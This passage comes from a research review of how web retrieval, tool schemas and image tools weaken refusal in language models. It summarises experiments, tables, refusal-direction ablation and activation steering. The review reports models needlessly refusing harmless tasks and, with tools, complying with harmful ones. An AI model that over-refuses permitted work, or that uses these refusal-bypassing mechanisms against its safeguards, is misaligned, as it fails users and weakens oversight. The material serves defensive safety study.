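Fetching beforehand splits one message into two, and the extra turn might give the model another chance to refuse. The greeting tests this by adding a turn while keeping the fetch in the same message as the harmful request. It lowered the average by 0.10 points, about a third of the 0.29-point drop from fetching beforehand, so the extra turn explains some of the difference but probably not most of it. Granite was again an exception, since the greeting lowered its score more than fetching beforehand did.

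Alternatively, a page may lose influence as the conversation moves on. If so, the score should keep falling as more messages separate the page from the request. One unrelated question lowered the average by a further 0.11 points, but a second lowered it by only 0.02. Most of the change came from moving the fetch into an earlier turn.

The researchers also tested whether models respond differently to text because it looks like a tool's output. They pasted the page into the prompt inside the labels that normally surround a tool's output, without any tool call. Eight of nine models still scored higher when they fetched the page themselves, by 0.17 points on average across the nine. But the labels seem to matter for some models. In the three smaller Qwen models, the gap between fetching and pasting was 0.43 points with ordinary pasted text and 0.24 with labelled text. Appearance may therefore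 explain nearly half of the extra harm in these models, where that harm was greatest.

These controls make commitment bias plausible, but they don't account for the order of the text. When the page is pasted or fetched beforehand, the harmful request comes after it, right before the answer. When the model fetches the page for the request, the page comes between the request and the answer. A long page there could make the request less prominent and so lower refusal, even if the model's earlier action has no effect. The greeting control has the same order, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. A simple test would be to paste the page after the harmful request.

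A smaller concern is that the system prompt in both fetching conditions told the model to call the tool first and to be "direct and efficient" in using it. These instructions could explain part of the 0.19-point gap between fetching and pasting, but not the gap between the two kinds of fetching, because both received them.

Nawal and colleagues repeated the comparison on six larger, mostly commercial models, using only pages that opposed the harmful act. Five scored 0.04 to 0.31 points higher when they fetched the page for the request. The sixth, DeepSeek-V3, showed the opposite pattern, with the judge marking 23.1% of its answers as harmful when it fetched the page for the request and 32.7% when it fetched it beforehand. Neither commitment nor the order of the text explains this reversal.

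### Refusal when tools are only visible

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the tool setting without any retrieved pages. They gave eight open-weight models (8 to 70 billion parameters) the harmful tasks from AgentHarm and changed the surrounding prompt in steps.

The steps went from plain conversation to agent wording, then to visible tools, and finally to an order to act. In the third step, the visible tools included those needed for the harmful task and seven general ones, such as web search, email and money transfer, but the model still had to answer in prose.

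The agent wording told the model to call a tool whenever one could do the job, which conflicts with the request for prose. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore ran the visible-tools step with and without that instruction. The table shows refusal rates as percentages.

| Model | Conversation | Agent wording | Visible tools, without call instruction | Visible tools, with call instruction | Order to act |
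|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

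Agent wording alone did not lower refusal consistently. Refusal rates rose by about 8 percentage points in two models and changed by less than 3 in the others. Making the tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models, and ordering the model to act lowered it further. The total drop from conversation to the order to act ranged from 15.5 points (Gemma-4-12B) to 84.4 points (Llama-3.1-8B).

Making tools visible without an instruction to call them accounted for 23% to 62% of this total fall in refusal rate, depending on the model. With the instruction, the share was 35% to 88%. Llama-3.1-70B had the largest share in both cases. Its refusal rate fell by 28.4 points overall, and 17.6 of those points (62%) appeared when the tools were visible but the instruction was absent. The 23% to 62% range is the better estimate of the effect of visibility because the other range also includes the effect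 of the instruction.

Refusal rates in conversation predict little about refusal rates with tools. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B refused about as often as Qwen3-8B in conversation but far less often when told to act, a difference that a developer would miss by testing only the chat version.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because the definition of refusal changes when the tools appear. From then on, no judge reads the answer, and any run without a call to one of the harmful task's tools counts as a refusal. A lower refusal rate with visible tools therefore means that the model made harmful calls despite being told to answer in prose. A harmful prose answer without such a call would count as a refusal, so the measure could miss some harm.

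However, the conversational refusal rates may overstate how often the models objected to harm. AgentHarm's requests are for actions that a model without tools cannot perform. Rodríguez and colleagues addressed part of this problem by excluding replies that only said the tools were missing. Even with those replies excluded, the models refused between 23% (Ministral) and 61% (gpt-oss-20b) of the harmless versions of the tasks in conversation. Some of the refusals that disappeared when the models were given tools may therefore have been needless.

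The figure for Llama-3.1-8B is probably the least reliable. In a separate check, the researchers used a larger set of AgentHarm requests and let models work through each task over several turns. Llama-3.1-8B refused 31.6% of these requests, compared with 7.5% with only one turn. The other models' refusal rates differed by at most about 7 percentage points and were as likely to be higher as lower, so their single-turn results seem reasonably representative.

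The same check shows that the calls often led to harmful work. In runs where a model called a harmful tool, it met on average between 46% and 89% of the task's criteria, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B was again the outlier, as it made harmful calls frequently but had the lowest completion score.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the models' internal activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests when tools were present. A failure to recognise harm is therefore unlikely to explain the lower refusal rates.

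### A zoom tool that adds no information

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) studied models that accept images as well as text. It used 7,937 harmful requests, each pairing a question with an image, from three published datasets. It tested eleven models on these requests with and without four tools, which were for labelling objects, zooming in, reading text in the image and running code on it.

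The researchers report a refusal failure rate, but their judge counted an answer as safe if it refused or gave a suitable warning, so this measure is closer to the unsafe-response rate used here. The refusal failure rate rose with tools for every model on every set of requests. Averaged over the three sets, it rose by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The average over all the models rose from 32.3% to 38.0%.

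To find out whether the tools' output caused the rise, Takehi and colleagues gave models only the zoom tool and compared a working version with a fake one that returned the original image unchanged. The failure rate was 34.0% with the real tool and 34.2% with the fake one, so the extra detail from zooming made almost no difference.

The researchers conclude that calling a tool matters more than what it returns. This is reasonable for zooming but less certain for the other tools. The test compares two zoom tools with each other, not with having no tool. If the models in this test were typical of all eleven, their failure rate without tools would have been about 32%. Zooming would then have raised it by about 2 percentage points, compared with nearly 6 for all four tools together. The labels, text and calculations that the other tools return could account for some of the difference.

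The instructions may also contribute. Takehi and colleagues repeated the main comparison on five commercial models with a very short prompt. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with the short prompt and 4.2 with the original longer one, so the prompt's length and structure made little difference. But in the short version, models with tools were still told to use them, while models without tools were told only to answer questions about images. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of being told to use them. Rodríguez and colleagues' results suggest that both can matter.

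Another analysis included only requests that each model had refused without tools. When the same model had tools but didn't call any, it still refused almost all of these requests. It refused less often as it made more calls. Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool outputs make the harmful request less prominent. Their finding that models refused more often when the original question and image were repeated just before the final answer supports this explanation. It also fits the idea that the order of the text contributes to what Nawal and colleagues call commitment bias.

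The link between calls and failures is weaker evidence, because the number of calls may partly reflect whether the model was already going to comply. A model that immediately identifies a request as harmful doesn't need to call a tool, while one that is likely to help may call several.

### Search tools and tools that act

These results appear to conflict. In Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment, visible tools alone lowered refusal by 6 to 39 points. But when Nawal and colleagues' models fetched off-topic pages, their average harmfulness score stayed near its closed-book level. In the control with an unrelated page, six models fetched a Wikipedia article about bicycles before receiving the harmful request and averaged 1.74, compared with 1.80 closed-book. In both cases the models had a visible tool, instructions for using it and a completed call, but their answers were no more harmful on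 average.

One likely reason is that the tools do different things. Nawal and colleagues' tool can only read a page, so the model still has to write anything harmful itself. Rodríguez and colleagues' tools can carry out the harmful act. Once the model can see them, it can complete part of the task with a short structured call instead of writing a harmful explanation.

The studies also count different kinds of failure, so the same model can look very unsafe or almost unchanged depending on whether researchers count tool calls or judge the written answers. Nawal and colleagues judged the answers and did not treat fetching a page as harmful. In a separate test, they gave 11 models an optional fetch tool and asked them to consult the web for harmful requests. The share of requests that led to a tool call ranged from 1.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 85.1% for Qwen2.5-3B. If each call counted as compliance,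 Qwen2.5-3B would appear to refuse at most 15% of the requests. But when it was given off-topic pages, its written answers were slightly less harmful than its closed-book ones.

The system prompts also differed. Nawal and colleagues used a standard safety prompt in every condition, telling the model to avoid harmful, dangerous or illegal content. Rodríguez and colleagues gave no such warning and told their agents to use their own judgement about which requests to carry out. Given how much the system prompt affected forbidden calls in Cartagena and Teixeira's study, this difference could explain a substantial part of the conflict.

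The type of tool and the way of counting are probably the main reasons, but the existing experiments can't separate them. A model can make a harmful call only if it has a tool that does something harmful, so the type of tool and the way of counting usually change together. Rodríguez and colleagues included web search among their general tools, but the models could always see the tools for the harmful task as well. Showing the models only the search tool and having a judge read their prose would isolate the effect of search.

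Nawal and colleagues' experiment applies better to a search agent that can only read. It suggests that most of the added risk comes from the relevant pages themselves, and that fetching them for the harmful request adds a smaller amount in some models. The KU Leuven figures from Rodríguez and colleagues apply better to an assistant that can also send messages, move money or run code. Many current assistants can both search and take such actions, and their developers can't assume that a low rate of harmful answers with search means a low rate of harmful actions.

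The fake zoom tool is consistent with this distinction. It can only return an image, and the judge assessed written answers, but the image was part of the harmful request, so the content was still relevant. A fake tool that returned an unrelated picture would be a closer match for Nawal and colleagues' off-topic pages.

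## Why does a model that recognises harm fail to refuse?

A model can comply with a harmful request even when its internal activity distinguishes that request from harmless ones. "Recognises" refers only to this distinction, not to understanding harm as a person would. The distinction is nearly as clear when the model has tools as in ordinary chat, but it leads to refusal less often. The format in which prompts describe tools seems to be part of the cause. For models that read web pages, the subject of the page probably matters more.

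### Measuring refusal inside a model

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. The refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, who compared the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations just before the model began its answer, averaged each set and subtracted:

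r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

Dividing r by its length gives a direction, r̂. Researchers can then project any new request onto this direction. They multiply each of the request's activations, h, by the matching number in r̂ and add up the results:

s = h · r̂

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (4, 3), by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). A new request with activations (4, 1) scores 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.8. The harmful average scores 5.2 and the harmless average 0.2, so the new request is closer to the harmful average.

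A direction computed this way could reflect any difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore computed candidate directions at many layers and positions, and chose the one that best controlled refusal on other instructions. In 13 open-weight models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction largely stopped refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

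Later work found more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each category of request that a model should decline. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates refusals on safety grounds from refusals because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Adding the direction for either kind generally increased refusals, most strongly in Llama models. The distinction matters for retrieval, where a model may decline only because the retrieved documents lack the answer.

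A single direction doesn't control refusal in every model. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) removed such a direction from each of five models. Refusals in chat fell in three models, including from 68% to 33% in Command-R-7B, but rose in the other two. The method may partly explain the mixed results, because they chose the layer where harmful and harmless requests differed most, not the one where the direction best controlled refusal. In four of the five models, the chosen direction also failed Arditi and colleagues' check for unwanted side effects.

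### Harm remains readable with tools

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether tools make harmful requests harder to distinguish from harmless ones. They computed two harm directions for each of their eight models, one from chat prompts and one from prompts with tools. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each direction separated harmful from harmless requests. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

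| Harm direction computed from | AUROC on chat prompts | AUROC on prompts with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.81–0.95 | 0.76–0.91 |
| Prompts with tools | 0.73–0.94 | 0.74–0.92 |

The direction computed from chat worked somewhat less well on prompts with tools in all eight models, but it still separated most requests correctly. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop, from 0.947 to 0.809, and the largest fall in refusals, but the two declines did not match closely across the other models.

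The AUROC can be high even when the model refuses very few requests, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If tools lowered every request's score by the same amount, the AUROC wouldn't change, but harmful requests might no longer score high enough to trigger refusal.

### A higher threshold for refusal

To find out how strong the harm signal must be before a model refuses, Rodríguez and colleagues compared each request's harm score with how often the model refused it. They defined the threshold as the score at which the model refuses half the time.

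With tools, the models rarely refused requests they scored below a certain level of harm and often refused those above it. In chat, they refused at high rates across almost the whole range of scores, so the threshold for refusal was higher with tools. The difference was greatest for the third of harmful requests that the models scored as least harmful, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat. The gap was smaller for the most harmful third.

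This is good evidence that models treat similar harm scores differently in the two settings, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In five of the eight models, the chat threshold was lower than the score of any harmful request in the test, so its exact value is unknown. The models also refused many harmless versions of these tasks in chat, so a low chat threshold may partly reflect a tendency to refuse such tasks whether or not they are harmful.

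The model may also represent harmfulness differently in the two settings, even when two requests have equal scores on a shared scale. The cosine similarity between the two harm directions was only 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

In the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, 81% to 100% of requests had lower harm scores with tools than in chat. But activations moved about as much along randomly chosen directions, so the tool setting seems to change the model's activations broadly, without specifically suppressing the harm signal.

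The threshold result is a correlation, because the researchers observed harm scores and refusals without changing the scores. In a separate test, they gradually removed refusal directions, and refusals with tools failed sooner than refusals in chat. They treat this as suggestive, since the same removal may affect the two settings differently. Deliberate attacks also overcame refusals more easily when the model had tools.

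### Removing neurons

Tools might also change which parts of the model produce the harm signal. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on individual neurons, the small units that do much of the computation within a layer. In four late layers, they identified which neurons contributed more to the harm signal with tools and which contributed more in chat.

They then neutralised each set by fixing its neurons at their average activity for harmless requests, and measured how much the harm score of new harmful requests fell. If both settings relied on the same neurons, the score should fall by about the same amount whichever set they neutralised.

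In all seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, when the model had tools, neutralising the tool neurons lowered the harm score more than neutralising the chat neurons. The reverse was true in chat. Each set also had a larger effect in its own setting than randomly chosen neurons that contributed about as much overall. gpt-oss-20b is harder to test this way because it uses different groups of neurons for different pieces of text.

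The result did not hold for attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of the text. In 8 of 28 comparisons, removing the heads chosen for the other setting lowered the harm score more than removing the heads chosen for the setting being tested. In 6 of 28, removing random heads had a larger effect than removing the chosen ones. The two settings therefore seem to use partly different neurons, but not clearly different attention heads.

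The test shows that the neurons affect the harm score, but it doesn't measure refusals. Using different neurons could be one reason the model fails to refuse when it has tools, or it could be a side effect of processing a different kind of prompt.

### How tool schemas weaken the signal

Rodríguez and colleagues found that most of the shift in the model's activations from the chat pattern to the acting pattern happened once tools became visible, before anyone told the model to act. The tool descriptions are therefore a plausible cause of the shift.

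Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied these descriptions in *Tool Specifications Matter*. They took 400 harmful requests and had a Claude model rewrite each as a harmless one with as few changes as possible. They presented the same requests in a chat format and in an agent format, which added a role description, instructions for using tools, and tool schemas. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in the chat format and 3% in the agent format.

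The researchers computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts and used it to score requests as they added each part of the agent format. The table shows the AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, lengthened to match the agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Chat with role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
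| Tool-use instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool schemas added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Schemas rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Schemas with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The schemas caused the largest drop in every model. Length had much less effect, and the lengthened chat prompt still reached 0.916 in Llama. Rewriting the schemas as plain text restored most of the separation, even though the model still received the tools' names, functions and inputs. Replacing the schemas' meaningful words with nonsense while keeping their structure made little difference.

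This is strong evidence that the structured format matters more than the information in it. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate this format with taking action. However, the rewriting also removed some details, such as which inputs were required, so it changed slightly more than the format.

The AUROC fell by 0.136 on average from chat to the full agent format. Adding the schemas lowered it by about 0.10, and another part of the drop came with the tool-use instructions.

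The fall in AUROC from 0.927 to 0.740 in Llama also has two causes. When the researchers computed a new refusal direction from the agent prompts, the AUROC was 0.834. About half of the fall therefore came from harmful and harmless requests becoming harder to separate, and the other half from the chat direction fitting the agent prompts less well. Rodríguez and colleagues likewise found that, in the same model, a direction computed from prompts with tools worked better on those prompts than one computed from chat.

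Pan and colleagues measured the average difference between activations with schemas and with plain-text descriptions. For harmful requests, the schemas moved activations away from refusal at every layer. To test whether this change affects behaviour, the researchers subtracted the average difference while Llama-3.1-8B generated its answers, leaving the prompt unchanged.

| Outcome | No change | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 12 |
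|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 5.0% | 47.5% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Made a harmful tool call | 95.0% | 45.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Invalid output | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 100.0% |

At a strength of 4, the change raised refusals from 5.0% to 47.5% with few invalid outputs. At higher strengths, harmful calls disappeared mainly because the model stopped producing usable output. The experiment is more convincing than a correlation because the researchers changed the activations directly. But they tested only one model this way and report no comparison with subtracting a random direction of the same size. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so the test may have used only about 40 requests.

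A search tool also needs a schema, so the same effect could occur with search, although Pan and colleagues did not test a search tool on its own. However, a schema may make harmful tool calls more likely without making written answers much more harmful, since fetching off-topic pages had little effect on answers in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*.

### Does the refusal direction control tool calls?

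If the internal signal that makes a model refuse in writing also controlled its tool calls, strengthening that signal should prevent those calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues tested this with a tool that fetches web pages. They computed a refusal direction from written answers with no tool present, excluding replies in which the model said it was unable to help. They then pushed activations along this direction just as each model decided whether to call the tool, and compared the effect with that of a random direction.

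| Model | Change in tool calls, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −71.4 |
| Hermes-3-8B | −33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | +0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 |

The direction clearly affected tool calls in four models, though Qwen2.5-7B called the tool more often instead of less. The effect was near zero in the other three models, but tool calling in those tests had already reached its upper or lower limit, which left little room for the direction to change it. These results therefore don't show that the direction has no influence in those models.

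The researchers also chose the strength of the push separately for each model, which may make the largest effects look more reliable than they are. Such choices mattered a lot in another of their experiments, where they computed a direction from the difference between requests with a harmful action and the same requests with neutral wording. Removing that direction raised calling by 13 to 51 percentage points in five models when they tested it on the requests they had used to choose it. On requests they had held back, removing it raised calling by only 2 to 10 points in four models and had no clear effect in the other three.

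Gupta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with tools for finance, healthcare, education and law. The refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of their five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls in all five, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. To test whether the weaker signal caused those calls, they restored it to its level in chat for each request.

This prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma-3-27B, although Gemma had made only about 39 unsafe calls. When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no call instead of a safer one. 80% to 96% of the calls the models still made were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

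The experiment may understate the role of refusal because, in some models, the chosen directions controlled even chat refusals poorly. Llama-3.1-70B's result is especially uncertain because its unsafe-call rate before the change was 61% in this test, compared with 29% in the main experiment. The tool prompts also asked for particular tools by name, so the weaker signal can't be attributed to the tools alone.

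### Text that activates stored knowledge

A page about the subject of a harmful request has a larger effect than an unrelated page fetched with the same tool, and tool schemas and refusal directions don't explain the difference. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal et al.) attributes it to stored knowledge that same-topic text activates. The paper's best evidence for this is the keyword-masking test.

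The test shows that a page's subject terms weaken refusal, but it doesn't show that they do so by activating the model's knowledge. The terms might instead make the request seem like an ordinary task based on a document. The evidence that the harmful details came from the model's memory is mostly correlational.

With Qwen2.5-7B, opposing pages raised the harmfulness score for 15.6% of the requests that the model's unrestricted version could answer harmfully from memory, compared with 34.5% of the other requests. This fits poorly with stored knowledge being the main cause, since we would then expect the first figure to be higher.

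Nawal and colleagues point out that, closed-book, the model already gave more harmful answers to the requests it knew how to answer, which left less room for an increase. This is reasonable, but the study's percentages imply that the model could answer only seven of the requests whose scores had risen, while another comparison in the study lists 14. Stored knowledge remains a plausible source of the harmful details, but it is less certain that activating it weakens refusal.

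### Tool outputs that dilute the request

The model may also fail to refuse because the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool outputs accumulate after it. Takehi and colleagues call this context dilution and tested it in two ways with their image tools.

Failures to refuse rose steadily as the number of tool calls went from one to two to three or more. This fits dilution, but it is only a correlation.

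In a second, more direct test, the researchers repeated the original question and image after the last tool output, just before the model gave its final answer. Refusal failures fell in every model and on every set of requests, by 7.6% on average. If that is a relative change, like the study's other percentages of this kind, the fall is about 3 percentage points, or roughly half of the 5.7-point rise that came with the tools.

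Repeating the request could also work for a reason unrelated to dilution, such as giving the model a second chance to consider whether to help. Takehi and colleagues do not report a matching test of repetition on a model without tools. If repetition increased refusals by a similar amount in that test, the benefit would have little to do with tool outputs.

When a model refused both with and without tools, the researchers compared how the two refusals began. With tools, 52.3% began by describing the image and 10.3% began with a safety concern. Without tools, 25.8% began with a safety concern. The researchers suggest that tool outputs draw the model's focus away from safety. But all of these answers were refusals, so the difference may only reflect how the models worded them.

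Dilution, where added text makes the harmful request less prominent, probably explains less of the effect of search. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* found that off-topic pages had little effect on refusal on average, though dilution alone should make them weaken it about as much as relevant pages do. Lu and colleagues did find that long unrelated texts made some models less safe, so dilution may still matter when a search returns thousands of words.

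Added text can also make a model refuse more often. When Maskey and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from three to seven while keeping the same pattern of harmful and harmless ones, a Llama model's refusals of harmless questions rose by about 20% to 25%.

### How far the explanations apply to search

Most of these explanations come from experiments with tools other than search. The table shows how researchers tested each one.

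| Explanation | Type of evidence | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Higher refusal threshold | Correlation | Tools for harmful tasks, with web search also visible |
| Different neurons for the harm signal | Intervention that measured harm scores, not refusals | Tools for harmful tasks |
| Tool schemas | Interventions on prompts and, in one model, on activations | A mixture of tools |
| Weaker refusal signal | Interventions with partial or mixed effects | Web-page fetching, and tools that take actions |
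| Stored knowledge | Intervention on page wording, and correlation for the source of details | Web-page fetching |
| Context dilution | Correlation for the number of calls, and intervention for repeating the request | Image tools |

The two studies by Nawal and colleagues most closely resemble web search, but in them the user usually supplied the page's address. None of the interventions used an agent that wrote its own search queries and chose among the results.

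Models with extended reasoning, which write out a chain of thought before answering, are also largely untested. Rodríguez and colleagues turned this feature off where they could, and Gupta and colleagues ran their tests without it. Most of the internal measurements come from just before the model writes its first word, but a reasoning model may decide much later whether to refuse, after considering the request and the tools. Its reasoning could draw the model's attention back to the harmful request, or add still more text between the request and the answer.

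## Which model families show the effect, and do recent frontier models?

Every major model family became less safe with retrieval or tools in at least one experiment. The size of the change varies so much between versions and settings that it is hard to predict from the model family alone. Recent commercial models also show the effect, but the best evidence comes from experiments with image-processing tools rather than web search.

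### Results by family

The table uses five measures, which can't be compared with one another:

- **Unsafe:** the unsafe-response rate, in percent.
- **Refusal:** the refusal rate, in percent. This is the only measure on which a higher figure is safer.
- **Score:** the average harmfulness score, from 1 to 5.
- **Accurate:** the percentage of harmful questions that the model answered correctly.
- **Failure:** the percentage of harmful image requests that the model neither refused nor met with a suitable warning.

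For An and colleagues' models, the rate with documents is the weighted average over safe and unsafe document sets, as in the earlier calculation for Llama-3-8B.

| Family | Model | Study | What the researchers added | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama-3-8B | An and colleagues | Wikipedia paragraphs | Unsafe | 0.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama | Llama-3-70B | An and colleagues | Wikipedia paragraphs | Unsafe | 1.8 | 8.4 |
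| Llama | Llama-3.1-8B | Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Article with the answer | Accurate | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Llama | Llama-3.1-8B | Nawal and colleagues | Fetched web page | Score | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| Llama | Llama-3.1-8B | Rodríguez and colleagues | Tools and an order to act | Refusal | 94.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama | Llama-3.1-70B | Rodríguez and colleagues | Tools and an order to act | Refusal | 89.2 | 60.7 |
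| Qwen | Qwen2.5-3B | Yu and colleagues | Wikipedia agent (SafeArena) | Refusal | 90 | 62 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Article with the answer | Accurate | 15.9 | 82.9 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | Nawal and colleagues | Fetched web page | Score | 1.97 | 3.45 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-32B | Nawal and colleagues | Fetched web page | Score | 1.92 | 2.64 |
| Qwen | Qwen3-32B | Rodríguez and colleagues | Tools and an order to act | Refusal | 96.8 | 29.5 |
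| Qwen | Qwen3-VL | Takehi and colleagues | Image tools | Failure | 28.5 | 36.9 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-122B | Takehi and colleagues | Image tools | Failure | 40.7 | 43.8 |
| Gemma | Gemma-7B | An and colleagues | Wikipedia paragraphs | Unsafe | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma | Gemma-3-4B | Yu and colleagues | Wikipedia agent (SafeArena) | Refusal | 88 | 63 |
| Gemma | Gemma-3-12B | Nawal and colleagues | Fetched web page | Score | 2.02 | 2.46 |
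| Gemma | Gemma-4-12B | Rodríguez and colleagues | Tools and an order to act | Refusal | 93.5 | 78.0 |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B v0.3 | An and colleagues | Wikipedia paragraphs | Unsafe | 20.5 | 37.1 |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B | Yu and colleagues | Wikipedia agent (SafeArena) | Refusal | 86 | 57 |
| Mistral | Ministral-3-8B | Rodríguez and colleagues | Tools and an order to act | Refusal | 72.5 | 45.4 |
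| Phi | Phi-3-Medium | An and colleagues | Wikipedia paragraphs | Unsafe | 3.5 | 13.7 |
| Phi | Phi-4-14B | Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Article with the answer | Accurate | 10.4 | 41.0 |
| Phi | Phi-4-mini | Nawal and colleagues | Fetched web page | Score | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| GPT | GPT-4o | An and colleagues | Wikipedia paragraphs | Unsafe | 3.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT | GPT-4o-mini | Yu and colleagues | Wikipedia agent (SafeArena) | Refusal | 75 | 68 |
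| GPT | gpt-oss-20b | Rodríguez and colleagues | Tools and an order to act | Refusal | 99.8 | 79.4 |
| GPT | GPT-5.4 | Takehi and colleagues | Image tools | Failure | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Claude | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | An and colleagues | Wikipedia paragraphs | Unsafe | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude | Claude Opus 4.6 | Takehi and colleagues | Image tools | Failure | 13.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 | Takehi and colleagues | Image tools | Failure | 20.8 | 25.5 |
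| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Takehi and colleagues | Image tools | Failure | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Takehi and colleagues | Image tools | Failure | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | Takehi and colleagues | Google's own image tools | Failure | 33.1 | 48.2 |
| Other | Granite-3.1-8B | Nawal and colleagues | Fetched web page | Score | 1.92 | 2.74 |
| Other | Zephyr-7B | An and colleagues | Wikipedia paragraphs | Unsafe | 38.5 | 38.8 |
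| Other | Kimi-K2.5 | Takehi and colleagues | Image tools | Failure | 39.4 | 42.1 |
| Other | Kimi-K2.6 | Takehi and colleagues | Image tools | Failure | 30.6 | 41.0 |
| Other | GLM-5V-Turbo | Takehi and colleagues | Image tools | Failure | 38.7 | 51.3 |
| Other | AdaReasoner-7B | Takehi and colleagues | Image tools | Failure | 66.3 | 71.2 |

The smaller Qwen2.5 models often change the most. With a fetched page, the harmfulness scores of the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions rose by 1.28 to 1.48 points, while the largest rise in any other family was Granite's 0.82. On SafeArena's tasks, however, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell further than Qwen2.5-3B's with all three of Yu and colleagues' search agents.

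Results for later Qwen models are mixed. Qwen3-32B's refusals fell by more than two-thirds when it had tools and was ordered to act, whereas Qwen3.5-122B changed little with image tools. These models differ from Qwen2.5 in size and training and were tested differently, so the results can't show whether the family has become safer.

Llama's results depend heavily on what the researchers gave the model. Llama-3.1-8B appears in three of the studies, so differences between versions can't explain the variation. It was the second safest of five models when its prompt contained an article with the answer, and its harmfulness score rose by only 0.29 points with a fetched page. With tools that could carry out the harmful act, it went from refusing nearly everything to refusing almost nothing. The fetched-page and tool results both have known problems (stray tool calls in one study and an unusually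 low single-turn refusal rate in the other), but correcting them probably wouldn't close so wide a gap.

Phi-4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had low levels of harm, but both became less safe with retrieved text. Phi-4-mini's harm score rose by 0.50 points with a fetched page, more than Llama's or Gemma's, but its score with a page (1.67) was still about the same as the next-safest model's score without one (1.68). The older Phi-3-Medium lacked this low baseline, and its unsafe-response rate roughly quadrupled with documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate about tripled, but only to 1.0%. With document sets labelled unsafe, it gave unsafe answers 6.8% of the time, the lowest rate of the eleven models in that study.

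A small change can also be a bad sign, because it may mean that the model seldom refused even without documents. Zephyr's developers built it from a Mistral model and removed the safety training, and it gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the questions with or without documents.

### Commercial models with retrieved pages

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues gave six larger models, most of them commercial, pages that opposed the harmful request. The first column of figures below shows how much these pages raised the average harmfulness score compared with no page. The second shows the commitment bias, the gap between fetching the page for the request and fetching it beforehand.

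| Model | Effect of an opposing page | Commitment bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 and 3.7) | +0.07 | +0.26 |
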